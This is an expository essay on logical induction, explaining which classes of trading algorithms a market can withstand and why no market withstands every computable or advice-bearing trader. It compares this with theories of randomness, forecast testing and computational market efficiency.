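If the sequence isn't normal, some finite-state gambler wins. Bienvenu and colleagues construct one by finding a block of digits after which the possible next digits don't occur with the expected frequencies. The gambler remembers just enough digits to recognise that block and bets only right after it appears.

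A polynomial-time trader has no such difficulty with Champernowne's number, because a short calculation gives any digit. The one-digit numbers fill the first 9 places, and the two-digit numbers fill the next 180. The 1,000th digit is therefore the 811th digit of the part made up of three-digit numbers. Since 811 = 3 × 270 + 1, it is the first digit of the 271st three-digit number, which is 370, so the 1,000th digit is 3. A trader that does this calculation each day and buys a share of the right sentence gains 90 cents a day. The number of steps needed to find the nth digit grows as a small power of the number of digits in n, so a linear-time trader can do the same.

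The finite-state gambler fails because the calculation starts from the position n, and a machine with a fixed number of states cannot keep track of a number that grows without limit. The traders in logical induction receive n as input each day, so even the simplest of them start with information that this gambler cannot store.

The result also depends on how the gambler bets. A trader that sells one share of "the nth digit is 0" every day needs no memory, yet it makes unlimited profit from the same ten-cent prices. Whole numbers don't begin with a 0, so zeros are a little rarer than other digits. The numbers from 1 to 999 contain 2,889 digits, of which 189 are zeros. The trader receives $288.90 for its shares and pays out $189, a profit of $99.90. By 9,999 its profit is $999.90, and it is never more than a dollar in debt. The proportion of zeros tends to a tenth, but so slowly that the gap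 between the number of zeros and a tenth of the digits keeps growing.

Schnorr and Stimm's theorem doesn't cover this trader because it always sells one share, however rich it is, so its stake becomes an ever smaller proportion of its money. A finite-state gambler can bet only finitely many proportions of its money. The advantage from the missing zeros shrinks towards nothing, so each of those proportions eventually becomes too large a bet for the advantage to justify. To define a class of traders by limiting their memory, one must therefore also fix the form of their bets.

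For gamblers who stake proportions of their wealth, the example shows that a market can withstand a class of traders even when its prices reflect very little knowledge. Its price of ten cents for "the nth digit is 7" matches the long-run frequency of sevens, both overall and on the days after any particular block of digits. No finite-state machine can find a set of days on which the price is systematically wrong, although anyone who can count could work out the digit and correct the price every day.

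Garrabrant and colleagues also define randomness relative to polynomial-time traders. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences is p in every part of the sequence that such traders' methods can pick out. A logical inductor's price on day n for the nth sentence of such a sequence tends to p. Champernowne's digits and the digits of pi taken in order don't qualify, because a program can compute the first n digits of either in polynomial time. For their main example, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at n = 4 has too many digits to write down.

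### Polynomial time as a model of feasibility

Complexity theorists had used polynomial time as their standard of feasible computation for about fifty years before logical induction. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis, named after Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, who both argued for it in the 1960s, says that a problem is feasible to solve exactly when some polynomial-time procedure solves it. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* sets out the usual case for the thesis and the standard objections.

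One reason for using polynomial time is again closure, since a polynomial-time program that calls another as a subroutine is still polynomial-time. Another is that the class is nearly the same on every ordinary kind of computer, which is not true of lower limits. For example, a simple machine with one memory tape needs about n² steps to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, while a machine with two tapes needs only about n. If logical induction used linear-time traders, its definition would have to specify the machine they run on, and the same market prices might satisfy the criterion for one machine but not for another.

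Cobham also described the class without mentioning machines or running times. In the version Aaronson gives, one starts with a few simple functions, such as addition and multiplication, and allows a few ways of building new functions from old ones, such as applying one function to the result of another, or repeating a function a limited number of times as long as the results don't grow longer. The functions one can build this way are exactly those that a machine can compute in polynomial time.

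There is some circularity in this. One of the starting functions turns a number with n binary digits into one with about n² digits. Applying it repeatedly gives n⁴ digits, n⁸ and so on, so polynomial growth is built into the definition. Aaronson accepts that this looks like bringing in polynomial time "through the back door", but points to descriptions from the 1990s, by Leivant and by Bellantoni and Cook, that avoid it. Several independent definitions lead to the same class, which is a good reason to think the class is natural but a weaker reason to think that everything in it is feasible.

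An obvious objection to using polynomial time as the limit is that it allows impractical running times, such as n¹⁰⁰ steps. Aaronson compares a procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps with one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ. At n = 1,000,000, the polynomial is 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the exponential is about 1.01. The exponential procedure takes fewer steps until n reaches about 31 trillion.

Aaronson replies that such running times rarely occur. In practice, polynomial-time procedures have so often turned out to be usable, and exponential ones unusable, that complexity theorists became comfortable equating the two distinctions. He considers it an open question why this works so well, and thinks the question deserves philosophical attention.

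This reply works less well for logical induction than for complexity theory. It concerns the procedures that people find for problems they care about, whereas the logical induction criterion covers every polynomial-time trader, including those that need n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. The criterion also leaves out traders that need 1.00000001ⁿ steps, which would be fast for the first billion days. If the aim is to protect a reasoner from any bookmaker who could really exist, polynomial time includes many bookmakers who could not exist and excludes some who could.

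Another objection is that polynomial limits ignore constants. An ordinary chessboard has a fixed size, so perfect play takes a fixed number of steps, which Aaronson puts at around 10⁶⁰. A constant is a polynomial, so perfect chess counts as easy by this standard. Similarly, a trader's program can contain any finite list of facts, such as the day on which to start trading or the truth about a thousand famous conjectures, and still run in polynomial time. For any single true sentence, there is a trader that only buys that sentence. A polynomial-time limit therefore does not distinguish hard sentences from easy ones when each is taken on its own.

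Aaronson's answer is to judge what someone knows by their ability to answer infinite families of questions. A person who can multiply 43 by 37 may be unable to factor 1,591 into those same two numbers, because fast general methods are known for multiplying but not for factoring. The theorems on timely learning follow the same approach, since they concern sequences of sentences rather than individual sentences.

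But a single question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard for most people if they treat it as a question about whole numbers in general, but easy if they treat it as one about numbers that end in 0. Aaronson suggests that a person knows the answer if they have a fast method for some family that contains the question, and recognise that the question belongs to it. A logical inductor must eventually do well on every family that a polynomial-time program can list, but there is no deadline, so belonging to an easy family doesn't guarantee a sentence a good price on any given day.

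Closure and independence of the machine are good reasons to prefer polynomial time to a fixed limit such as n² steps, but they don't justify stopping there, because a much larger class has the same properties. This class contains the traders that take up to 2 to the power nᵏ steps, for any fixed k. Replacing n by n² turns this limit into 2 to the power n²ᵏ, which has the same form, and repeating the work of all earlier days multiplies the number of steps by at most n.

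## What stronger traders would add, and why no market withstands them all

Exponential-time traders, which can run for up to 2^(nᵏ) steps, can find patterns that polynomial-time traders are too slow to find. One can build a market that withstands them by running the usual algorithm with a longer list of traders. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* uses this method with a higher time limit to build a logical inductor whose prices for a sequence of hard sentences must approach the truth by day n, because the added traders have time to work out the answers.

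Scott Garrabrant has also proved that every logical inductor already contains a market that withstands exponential-time traders, which consists of the inductor's prices on a few widely spaced days.

### Reading the prices on later days

Let P be a logical inductor over a deductive process D. Let R be the market whose prices on day n are P's prices on day 2^(2^n), and let E be the deductive process that has announced by day n whatever D has announced by day 2^(2^n). Then no exponential-time trader exploits R relative to E.

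| n | 2^n | Day of P that supplies R's nth price list, 2^(2^n) | Steps taken by a trader with limit 2^(n²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 512 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 33,554,432 |

For the proof, suppose that some exponential-time trader T exploits R. A second trader, T′, can then copy T's trades in the original market P. On day m, T′ checks whether m has the form 2^(2^n). If it does, T′ runs T's program on input n, replaces each reference to the price on day i with a reference to the price on day 2^(2^i), and places the resulting order. Otherwise, T′ places no order.

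T′ runs in polynomial time because its time limit depends on m, which is far larger than n. T takes at most about 2^(nᵏ) steps. Since 2^n outgrows nᵏ for every fixed k, the day number m = 2^(2^n) eventually exceeds the number of steps. With k = 2, the trader in the table takes more steps than the day number at n = 3, but fewer from n = 5 onwards. Changing the dates adds little work, since 2^(2^i) has only 2^i + 1 binary digits.

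After day 2^(2^n), T′ has the same cash and shares that T has after day n, and it keeps them until its next trading day. Meanwhile, the process may rule out some plausible worlds but never adds any, so the net worth of T′ takes no new values. Therefore, if T's net worth is bounded below but not above, so is that of T′. T′ is then a polynomial-time trader that exploits P, which contradicts the assumption that P is a logical inductor.

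The days can be closer together if the traders are somewhat weaker. If they may take 2^(cn) steps for any fixed c, it is enough to read P on days m = 2^n, because 2^(cn) equals m^c, which is polynomial in m. When c = 3 and n = 10, the day is 1,024 and the trader's limit is 2^30 = 1,024³ steps. These days would not be enough for the proof if a trader took 2^(n²) steps, because that equals m^n, whose exponent grows with n.

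The argument also works for much higher time limits. Let t(n) be any increasing function that a program can compute in about t(n) steps. Reading P on days t(1), t(2), t(3), ... gives a market that withstands every trader whose running time is polynomial in t(n). Every computable time limit lies below some such function, so a single logical inductor contains a market for each limit.

### What the later days cannot give

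An exponential-time trader can therefore compute on day n what a polynomial-time trader can compute on day 2^n. Suppose it takes 2^n steps to work out whether the nth sentence of a sequence is true. A polynomial-time trader has enough time to work this out on day 2^n, so a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence must approach the right answer by then. A market that withstands exponential-time traders must do as well by day n.

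This is a large difference in practice. If each price list took one calendar day, R's fifth list would appear after nearly 12 million years. But day numbers don't measure a market's computing time, and an algorithm that runs exponential-time traders directly also needs more time for each day. The theorem doesn't show which method needs less computation to produce prices of a given quality.

There is also no computable date by which the prices are sure to be close to their final values. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by supposing that a program could compute, for every sentence φ and every margin, a day after which the price of φ is within that margin of 1 if φ is provable. Two searches, run at once, would then determine whether any given φ is provable. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second tries smaller and smaller margins and looks for a later day than the program gives on which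 the price is still outside the margin. If φ has a proof, the first search finds it. If it has none, the price does not tend to 1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. Since no program can decide in general what is provable in arithmetic, the supposed program cannot exist.

The theorem also requires the change of deductive process from D to the faster E. Relative to D, even a trader that needs only about n steps can exploit R, so R does not withstand all exponential-time traders. If D is the standard process, which announces theorems in order of proof length, then by day 5 E has announced every theorem with a proof of up to about 4.3 billion characters.

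This trader bets on the false equation 1 + 1 + … + 1 = 1, with n + 1 ones on the left. The equation is too long to appear in anything D has output by day n, so it is true in some of the worlds plausible on that day. But except for the first few values of n, D refutes it long before day 2^(2^n), when P sets the price that R uses.

P's price for a refuted sentence on day m must be at most some constant times 2^(−m) to keep traders' gains bounded. A polynomial-time trader can write the number 2^m on day m, so it can sell that many shares of the sentence without risk and gain 2^m times the price.

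A trader can buy n shares of the equation for day n in market R, paying at most a constant times n · 2^(−m), where m = 2^(2^n). Its total spending over all days is finite. Yet on day n, the shares are worth n dollars in some world that is plausible according to D. The trader therefore has unlimited possible gains with only bounded possible losses, so it exploits R relative to D. This shows that a market can fail the criterion because its prices become accurate too far ahead of its deductive process.

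The converse of the theorem also fails. If we change a logical inductor's price for "1+1=2" to 50 cents on every day that isn't of the form 2^(2^n), the market R made from the remaining days is unchanged and still withstands exponential-time traders. But the price in the altered market keeps jumping between 50 cents and nearly a dollar, and a trader who buys one share on each altered day exploits that market.

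### The trader that computes the market's price

One can raise the traders' time limit to any computable function, but a trader with enough time to run the market's own program can exploit the market. This trader bets on the liar sentence, which is true exactly when its price that day is below 50 cents. The continuity condition doesn't stop the trader, because it applies only to the formula the trader outputs, and the trader can do any calculation it has time for before writing that formula.

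On day n, the trader runs the market's program to find the price p of the day's liar sentence. If p is below 1/2, the sentence is true, and the trader buys one share and gains 1 − p, which is more than 1/2. Otherwise the sentence is false, and the trader sells one share and gains p, which is at least 1/2. Each order is for a fixed number of shares and doesn't refer to any price, so it is continuous.

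Setting a price very close to 50 cents protects the market from traders whose orders change gradually, but not from the trader that has computed the price. At 49.99 cents, that trader still buys a whole share and gains 50.01 cents.

These gains count as exploitation only if the trader also limits its risk, so it waits for the deductive process to settle each bet before making another. The process eventually settles every bet because the market's program computes a definite price, and that computation can be traced in an arithmetic proof that shows whether the liar sentence is true. The trader can lose at most 50 cents on the open bet, so after k settled bets its net worth is at least k/2 − 1/2 in every plausible world, and this grows without limit.

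The waiting adds little to the computing time, because the trader doesn't have to detect each settlement immediately. The trader also doesn't need to recompute old prices, because it can work out when it may trade again from the times at which the process settles the bets.

So no polynomial-time program can compute a logical inductor's prices, and some of the long running time of logical inductors is unavoidable. If such a program existed, the trader just described would also run in polynomial time and would exploit the market. The argument uses only the price of the liar sentence each day. If that price could be computed in polynomial time, the market would fail however long its other prices took to compute.

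The same reasoning applies to any larger class that gives traders enough time for this bookkeeping. One example is the class of primitive recursive programs, in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. These programs can run for far longer than exponential time. The standard algorithm for producing a market that withstands polynomial-time traders is primitive recursive if the deductive process is, so some primitive recursive trader exploits that market. Since a program can list all primitive recursive programs, the algorithm can also produce a market that withstands every primitive recursive trader, but that market's prices are not primitive recursive.

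No computable market can withstand every computable trader, because for any program that sets the prices, some computable trader can run that program and exploit the market by betting on the liar sentence. The logical induction algorithm already fails for this class because no program can list exactly the traders that always finish, but the simulation argument also rules out every other way of computing a market.

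### Every trader has a market, and every market has a trader

Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves closely related results about ordinary asset prices. The simplest version has one asset, whose price rises or falls by a fixed percentage each period. A program calculates the next move from the trader's earlier positions. A trader that has the program can run it first, then hold the asset before a rise and sell it short (sell borrowed shares) before a fall. The trader gains every period, and if it stakes everything it has each time, it doubles its money every period. The proof needs no liar sentence, because the trader profits from the next price change, not from the truth of a sentence.

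In the other direction, Svozil proves that for any program that always returns an exact trading position, there is a computable sequence of prices on which every position it takes loses money. In one example, a trader holds one share in the first period, is short one share in the second and stays out of the market in the third. The price starts at 100 and moves by 10% each period.

| Period | Price change | Svozil's trader: position | Gain | A trader that knows the prices: position | Gain |
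|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 90 | +1 | −10 | −1 | +10 |
| 2 | 90 to 99 | −1 | −9 | +1 | +9 |
| 3 | 99 to 108.9 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +9.9 |

The first trader loses 19 in total, while the second gains 28.9 from the same prices. One could construct a different sequence of prices that defeats the second trader, and so on. Svozil presents the construction as a restatement of a familiar diagonal argument, in which one uses a proposed universal method to build a case where the method fails.

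Both results allow the responding program to depend on the one it responds to, but two programs can't both be the responder. Let +1 stand for a rise or for holding the asset, and −1 for a fall or for being short. The trader succeeds if its position equals the next price move, and the market succeeds if the two are opposite, so no pair of values lets both succeed. Svozil notes that if each program begins by simulating the other on the current period and waits for the result, neither finishes.

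The standard algorithm for logical induction would run into the same loop without its time limits. To set the day's prices, it must run the traders on its list, and one of them may itself run the algorithm to find those prices. The time limit breaks the loop because that trader runs out of time and places no order. The algorithm's guarantee then doesn't cover what the trader would have done with more time.

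A reflective oracle is another way to avoid the loop. In *bounded oracle induction*, traders can ask the oracle about the market's probabilities, up to and including the current day's. They can approximate a probability as closely as they like by repeated halving, asking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. They still can't exploit the market, because the oracle can answer at random in borderline cases.

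Suppose half of the market's probability for some sentence comes from a trader that always opposes the market. This trader asks the oracle whether the market's probability is above 50%, and gives the sentence probability 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The other half comes from traders who together give the sentence 60%. If the market's probability were above 50%, the oracle would always answer yes, and the market's probability would come out at 30%. If it were below 50%, the oracle would always answer no, and the market's probability would come out at 80%. The only consistent value is exactly 50%, with the oracle answering yes 60% of the time. The opposing trader then gives the sentence 40% on average, which averages with the other traders' 60% to give 50%.

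Like the simulating trader, this trader has access to the current price, but it can't use that price to bet reliably on one side. The solution gives the market and its traders the same hypothetical device, so it doesn't provide an ordinary program that withstands all ordinary programs.

### One bit of advice a day

The simulating trader does a long calculation each day but uses only one bit of the result: whether the price of the liar sentence is below 50 cents. It would do just as well if it were given that bit. In complexity theory, advice is extra information that depends only on the size of the input, or here on the day number. Advice can be arbitrary, so there may be no program that can produce it.

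For any computable market, let the advice for day n be 1 if the price of the day's liar sentence is below 50 cents and 0 otherwise. A trader buys one share when the advice is 1 and sells one when it is 0, waiting for each bet to settle as before. It makes the same unlimited profit as the simulating trader but does almost no computation. So no computable market withstands every trader in a class that allows one arbitrary bit of advice a day, even if the traders must run very fast.

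A finite amount of advice would make no difference, since a trader's program can already contain any finite list of facts. Only an endless supply does harm, because no program can contain infinitely many bits, and computing them would take more than the polynomial time traders are allowed.

Choosing the advice after the market is fixed also makes a difference. Suppose that fair coin tosses decide whether the price of Svozil's asset rises or falls, and that a trader can never lose more than C dollars. Svozil shows that the probability of its being K dollars ahead at any time up to a given date is at most C/(C + K). A trader who can lose ten dollars therefore has at most one chance in ten of being 90 dollars ahead by that date. This holds for every trader that bets before the toss, including those that no program can compute. But once the coins have landed, the list of results is a possible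 sequence of advice, and a trader given that list beforehand would have won every bet.

### Markets that no program can compute

Some uncomputable markets withstand every computable trader. The standard algorithm can produce one if it has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any program eventually finishes. On day n, the algorithm uses the oracle to find which of the first n programs in a list of all programs finish on input n. It runs those, treats any valid orders as usual, and ignores the rest. Every computable trader is on the list, and the simulating trader is no longer a threat because it would need the oracle to compute the prices.

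A similar result holds for Svozil's asset. An infinite sequence of rises and falls is computably random if no computable trader with bounded losses can make unlimited gains from it. No program can generate such a sequence, since a trader could run the program and win every bet, but fair coin tosses produce one with probability 1. A market made of coin tosses withstands computable traders without containing any information that they lack, whereas the market with the halting oracle must also learn whatever patterns they can find.

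In an online discussion of logical induction, one reader asked whether the theory would become trivial without a limit on the traders' computing time. A trader with a halting oracle could look up whether each sentence is provable, refutable or neither, so the prices might reach their final values after a single step. The reply was that removing the time limit only lets computable traders run for as long as they like. It doesn't give them a halting oracle, which answers questions that no program can answer.

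The reply added that even an all-knowing trader would not make the prices settle at once, because the criterion rules out only unlimited profit. If such a trader were at the top of the standard algorithm's list, with a budget of one dollar, it could find mispriced sentences on many days before its gains approached the limit of 12 dollars.

A market that used a logical inductor's final prices from the first day would fail the criterion. It would price every refutable sentence at zero. On each day n, a trader could then buy n shares of the false equation 1 + 1 + … + 1 = 1, with n + 1 ones. The shares would be free, so the trader could never lose money. On day n the standard deductive process has not yet refuted that equation, so in some plausible world the shares are worth n dollars. The trader therefore exploits the market without using any information that the prices lack.

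The same equations show that advice also defeats uncomputable markets. A computable deductive process settles each equation, but it may never settle the liar sentence, which here is about prices that no program can compute, so the liar sentence can't be used for this. Let cₙ be the market's price on day n for the equation with n + 1 ones. A trader with one bit of advice a day can profit whether or not cₙ tends to zero.

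If the prices don't tend to zero, they exceed some fixed amount, say one cent, on infinitely many days. The advice marks some of these days, far enough apart for the process to refute each equation before the next marked day. On each marked day, the trader sells one share of that day's equation. It gains more than a cent each time and never risks more than a dollar.

If the prices do tend to zero, the advice marks a sequence of successively later days, with cₙ at most 1/(k · 2ᵏ) on the kth marked day. On that day, the trader buys k shares for at most 1/2ᵏ dollars, so all its purchases together cost at most one dollar. But on the kth marked day there is a plausible world in which its newest shares pay k dollars, so its net worth there is at least k − 1.

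An ordinary trader can also refer to cₙ in its orders, but it can't make the all-or-nothing purchases of the second case, because its orders must vary continuously with the price. The market can set prices at which the trader buys only a small fraction of a share each day. Each day's equation is different, so by the time the fractions add up to k shares, the process may have refuted most of the equations the trader bought shares in.

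Neither case assumes anything about how the market sets its prices, so one bit of arbitrary advice a day is enough to defeat any market, computable or not. A trader that can compute cₙ can mark the days without advice, so traders with a halting oracle can exploit any market whose prices are computable with that oracle.

The traders with advice cannot all be put on a list, because no list contains every infinite sequence of bits, as Georg Cantor proved. The computable traders can be listed, because programs are finite strings of symbols and these can be put in order, even though no program can pick out the ones that always finish. If the standard algorithm need not be a program, it works for any list of traders. On day n it combines only the first n traders, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees suitable prices for their combined order.

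## Is any class of tests less arbitrary than the others?

Every market can be exploited by some trader, so a definition like the logical induction criterion has to exclude some traders. Theories of randomness, forecasting and financial markets have the same problem, because their definitions of "random", "well predicted" and "efficient" each depend on a chosen set of tests. If researchers in one of these fields had found a principled way to choose the set, it could be used for logical induction too.

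### Random sequences

In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed two conditions for a sequence of coin tosses to be random. The proportion of heads must tend to a limit, say one half, and it must tend to the same limit among any tosses a gambler picks without first seeing their results. A method of picking tosses, such as "every second toss" or "every toss that follows three heads", is called a selection rule.

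Von Mises couldn't allow every conceivable rule, because for any sequence of tosses, some set of positions happens to contain exactly the tosses that land heads. Similarly, for any market, some sequence of advice defeats it. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed allowing only the rules that a program can carry out. This was a good place to stop because several very different definitions of computation had by then turned out to be equivalent, so the limit didn't depend on which one was used.

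But Jean Ville had already shown in 1939 that selection rules miss some obvious regularities. He proved that for any list of rules, some sequence satisfies all of them even though heads never fall behind tails. Suppose the list contains every computable rule. If the lead of heads over tails stayed below some limit, there would be a largest lead M that it reached infinitely often, and after some toss it would never exceed M. From then on, every toss that followed a return to M would have to be tails. A program can pick exactly those tosses, so the sequence would fail one of the rules. The lead must therefore pass every limit, and a gambler who bets one dollar on heads every time is never behind and makes unlimited profit.

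This gambler does very little computation, yet it finds a pattern that every computable selection rule misses. Ville therefore replaced the rules with betting strategies. A sequence counts as random if no strategy in the chosen set exploits it, in the same sense as in logical induction. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf used a broader kind of test, which a program can approximate but need not compute exactly. These tests exclude some sequences that withstand every computable betting strategy. So even with Church's limit, the form of the tests is still a choice.

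In the early 1990s Jack Lutz developed resource-bounded measure, which puts time limits on the betting strategies and gives a different notion of randomness for each limit. None of these limits stands out. A program can produce a sequence that withstands all gamblers with a limit of order n² by combining them into one gambler, much as the trading firm combines traders, and choosing each toss so that the combined gambler doesn't gain. Such a choice always exists because a fair bet can't make money on both heads and tails. Gamblers with a somewhat higher polynomial limit can then win by running the program to predict each toss, and the same happens at any other computable time limit.

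### Tests that check the answer afterwards

Research on forecasting adds a limit on the forecaster's computing power. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain each day, and after n days a test passes or fails the whole record. A reasonable test should almost always pass someone who knows the true probabilities. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that for any such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass with high probability, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. His theorem doesn't limit how much computation this forecaster may need.

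In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) prove that a forecaster may need a very large amount of computation to pass a test. For their first result, they take any time limit t(n) and construct a test that takes only a polynomial factor longer, and a sequence of outcomes on which every forecaster within the limit eventually fails the test.

For a single forecaster, the construction runs the forecaster's program each day and chooses an outcome that the forecaster gives a probability of at most 50%. After 20 days, the forecaster has given the resulting sequence a probability of at most about one in a million. The test fails a forecaster only if exactly this sequence occurs and the forecaster gave it a probability below some small threshold ε. Someone who knows the true probabilities will almost certainly pass, because if the true probability of the sequence is below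 ε, the sequence will almost certainly not occur. To cover all forecasters within the limit, the construction takes turns choosing outcomes against each of them. The trader that computes the market's price of the liar sentence and bets against it uses a similar method.

The second result concerns a test that runs in linear time. The outcomes, written as zeros and ones, encode a number followed by a list of its proposed prime factors, for example 1,591 followed by 43 and 37. If the factors are right, the test calculates the probability the forecaster gave them once the number was known, and fails the forecaster if this is below ε. Otherwise the forecaster passes.

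To pass the test whatever happens, a forecaster must give the right factors of every number a probability of at least about ε. If ε is 1%, anyone could draw lists of factors at random from the forecasts and expect a correct one about once in a hundred draws. Checking a list is easy, so the forecaster would provide a fast way to factor any number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on ordinary computers. Fortnow and Vohra also construct a linear-time test that only a forecaster able to solve PSPACE-hard problems can pass. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time.

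A polynomial-time trader can't penalize a market in this way. It has to trade before the deductive process announces the factors, so it would need to find them itself, while the test only has to check them afterwards. If factoring is as hard as most people think, a logical inductor can give the correct factors of the nth number a tiny probability on day n and lose nothing to such traders. A limit on the running time of tests therefore sets a very different standard depending on whether they act after the outcome or must bet before it.

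### Leaving the set of tests open

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) make the set of tests a parameter of their definition rather than looking for a single correct set. In their example, a medical board audits a program that predicts patients' chances of surviving for five years. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or simulated ones. If the program gives a patient a 70% chance, the simulated outcome is "survives" with 70% probability.

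A distinguisher is a procedure that examines such a file and outputs 0 or 1. Given a set of distinguishers and a margin ε, the program satisfies outcome indistinguishability if every distinguisher A in the set obeys

| Pr(A outputs 1 on a real outcome) − Pr(A outputs 1 on a simulated outcome) | ≤ ε.

Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no distinguisher in the set can tell from the files which are which. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival then passes, although it is wrong about all of them. Its forecasts are as good as the tests can require, just as a price of 10% is for a particular value of a digit of pi that no trader can predict.

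Dwork and colleagues leave the set of distinguishers open, so they can calculate what each choice requires. In the table, s is the size of the distinguishers, measured in logic gates, d is the length of a patient's file, and c is a constant that may differ from row to row.

| What the distinguishers can see | Size of program that is always enough |
|---|---|
| The file and the outcome | c·s/ε² |
| Also the prediction for that patient | c·s/ε² |
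| Also the predictions for up to q other patients of their choice | s·q^(c/ε²) |
| Also the program's code (for distinguishers of polynomial size) | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated the real causes of survival are. In the first two rows, reducing ε from 10% to 1% makes the bound a hundred times larger. The third row is much worse, and Dwork and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of a counting problem is true.

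The proof uses distinguishers that draw on the program's own predictions. Suppose the outcomes for one group of patients encode the answers to a fairly hard problem, and those for a second group encode the answers to a harder one. A fast distinguisher may be able to solve the harder problem if it can look up answers to the easier one. If the program predicts the first group correctly, the distinguisher can use those predictions to check the second group. With many such groups, the program can pass the fast distinguishers' tests only by solving a problem that they could never solve alone. Traders in logical induction have similar access to predictions, because their orders can refer to the price of any sentence.

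### Forecasts that correct past errors

When outcomes arrive one at a time and may follow any pattern, a forecaster can pass a chosen set of tests by selecting each forecast to correct the errors made so far. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced this simple method, called defensive forecasting, in 2005, and Perdomo and Recht explain it in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025).

The simplest test compares the average forecast with the average outcome. A forecaster can pass it by repeating the previous day's outcome, because the two averages then differ by at most 1/T after T days. If the outcomes alternate, this forecaster is completely confident and wrong every day from day 2 onwards, but it still passes. A stricter pair of tests makes the same comparison separately for odd and even days. A forecaster can pass both by repeating the outcome from two days earlier.

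| Day | Outcome | Forecast for the single test | Forecast for the two separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Here the second forecaster does much better only because of the choice of tests. Neither forecaster does any difficult computing or has a theory of what produces the outcomes.

In general, the method starts with a chosen list of features, quantities computed from the day's circumstances and possibly from the forecast itself. For each possible forecast p, it adds up the past errors, giving more weight to days whose features resemble today's. If it finds a p between 0 and 1 that makes this sum zero, it announces that p. Otherwise it announces 0 or 1, whichever would push the errors back towards zero. The features must vary continuously with p, for the same reason that traders' orders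 must vary continuously with prices.

Perdomo and Recht prove that the average error, weighted by any of the features, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many days. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, extend the method to outcomes with many parts and to certain infinite sets of tests. One of their examples is a daily forecast of rainfall in all 50 US states. The tests check the average for each state and whether the forecast correctly reflects how rainfall in any two states varies together. Daily computing time grows only logarithmically with the number of days.

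This takes far less computation than running a logical inductor, but the set of tests is also much narrower. It consists of weighted sums of features that someone chose in advance, whereas a polynomial-time trader can test for any pattern it has time to compute.

The existence of suitable forecasts doesn't help us choose the set of tests. *Predictions as statements and decisions* includes a version of a lemma by Leonid Levin for a game in which a sceptic bets against a forecaster. Each day, the sceptic announces how the bet will depend on the forecast and the outcome, and then the forecaster chooses a forecast. If the bets are fair and satisfy a weak form of continuity, the forecaster can always prevent the sceptic's money from increasing. This holds however much computing the sceptic did to choose the bet, but it doesn't guarantee that a program can find the forecast in a reasonable time.

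### Markets that are efficient for some traders

Economists call a market efficient if its prices reflect all available information, so that nobody can profit by analysing that information. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, argue that efficiency makes sense only relative to a trader's computing resources. Under their definition, a market is efficient with respect to some amount of time or memory if no strategy limited to that amount makes a profit. The same market can then be efficient for a day trader but not for a hedge fund with powerful computers.

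They study strategies that remember only the last m price changes. For every m, they construct a market that is efficient for strategies with memory m but not for those with memory m + 1. When m is 1, the price changes come in groups of three. The first two are +1 or −1 at random, and the third is their product, as in

+1, −1, −1.

Any two neighbouring changes are independent, so a trader who remembers only one change learns nothing about the next. A trader who remembers two can multiply them, which always correctly predicts the third change in a group. The product is no better than a guess for the other two changes, so on average the trader gains one correct prediction per group.

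Hasanhodzic and colleagues also let trades affect prices in their model. A correct prediction moves the price change one unit closer to zero, as if the trader had used up part of the opportunity. They construct a repeating pattern of price changes from which a trader with long memory can expect to gain 2 per repetition. If a trader with short memory goes first, the long-memory trader's expected gain rises to 4.

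This happens because the pattern contains two places that look the same to the trader with long memory but are followed by opposite changes. A change of size 30 comes before each place. The trader with short memory can predict only one of these changes, and reduces it to 29. The trader with long memory can then tell the two places apart and profit at both. If another trader with long memory had gone first, it would have reduced both changes to 29, and the places would still look the same. A market's efficiency for one class of traders can therefore depend on which other traders have already acted.

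Other papers on finance use different classes, so the study of real markets has not led to an agreed class either. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) uses polynomial time. P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions such a program can check. The paper argues that finding the best trading strategy gets exponentially harder as the strategy uses a longer price history, so prices could reflect everything in the past record only if P = NP. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) instead analyses efficiency with respect to finite-state machines, on the grounds that this is closer to current market conditions. It suggests a machine whose memory grows in proportion to its input as the limiting case.

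### Predicting every efficiently generated sequence

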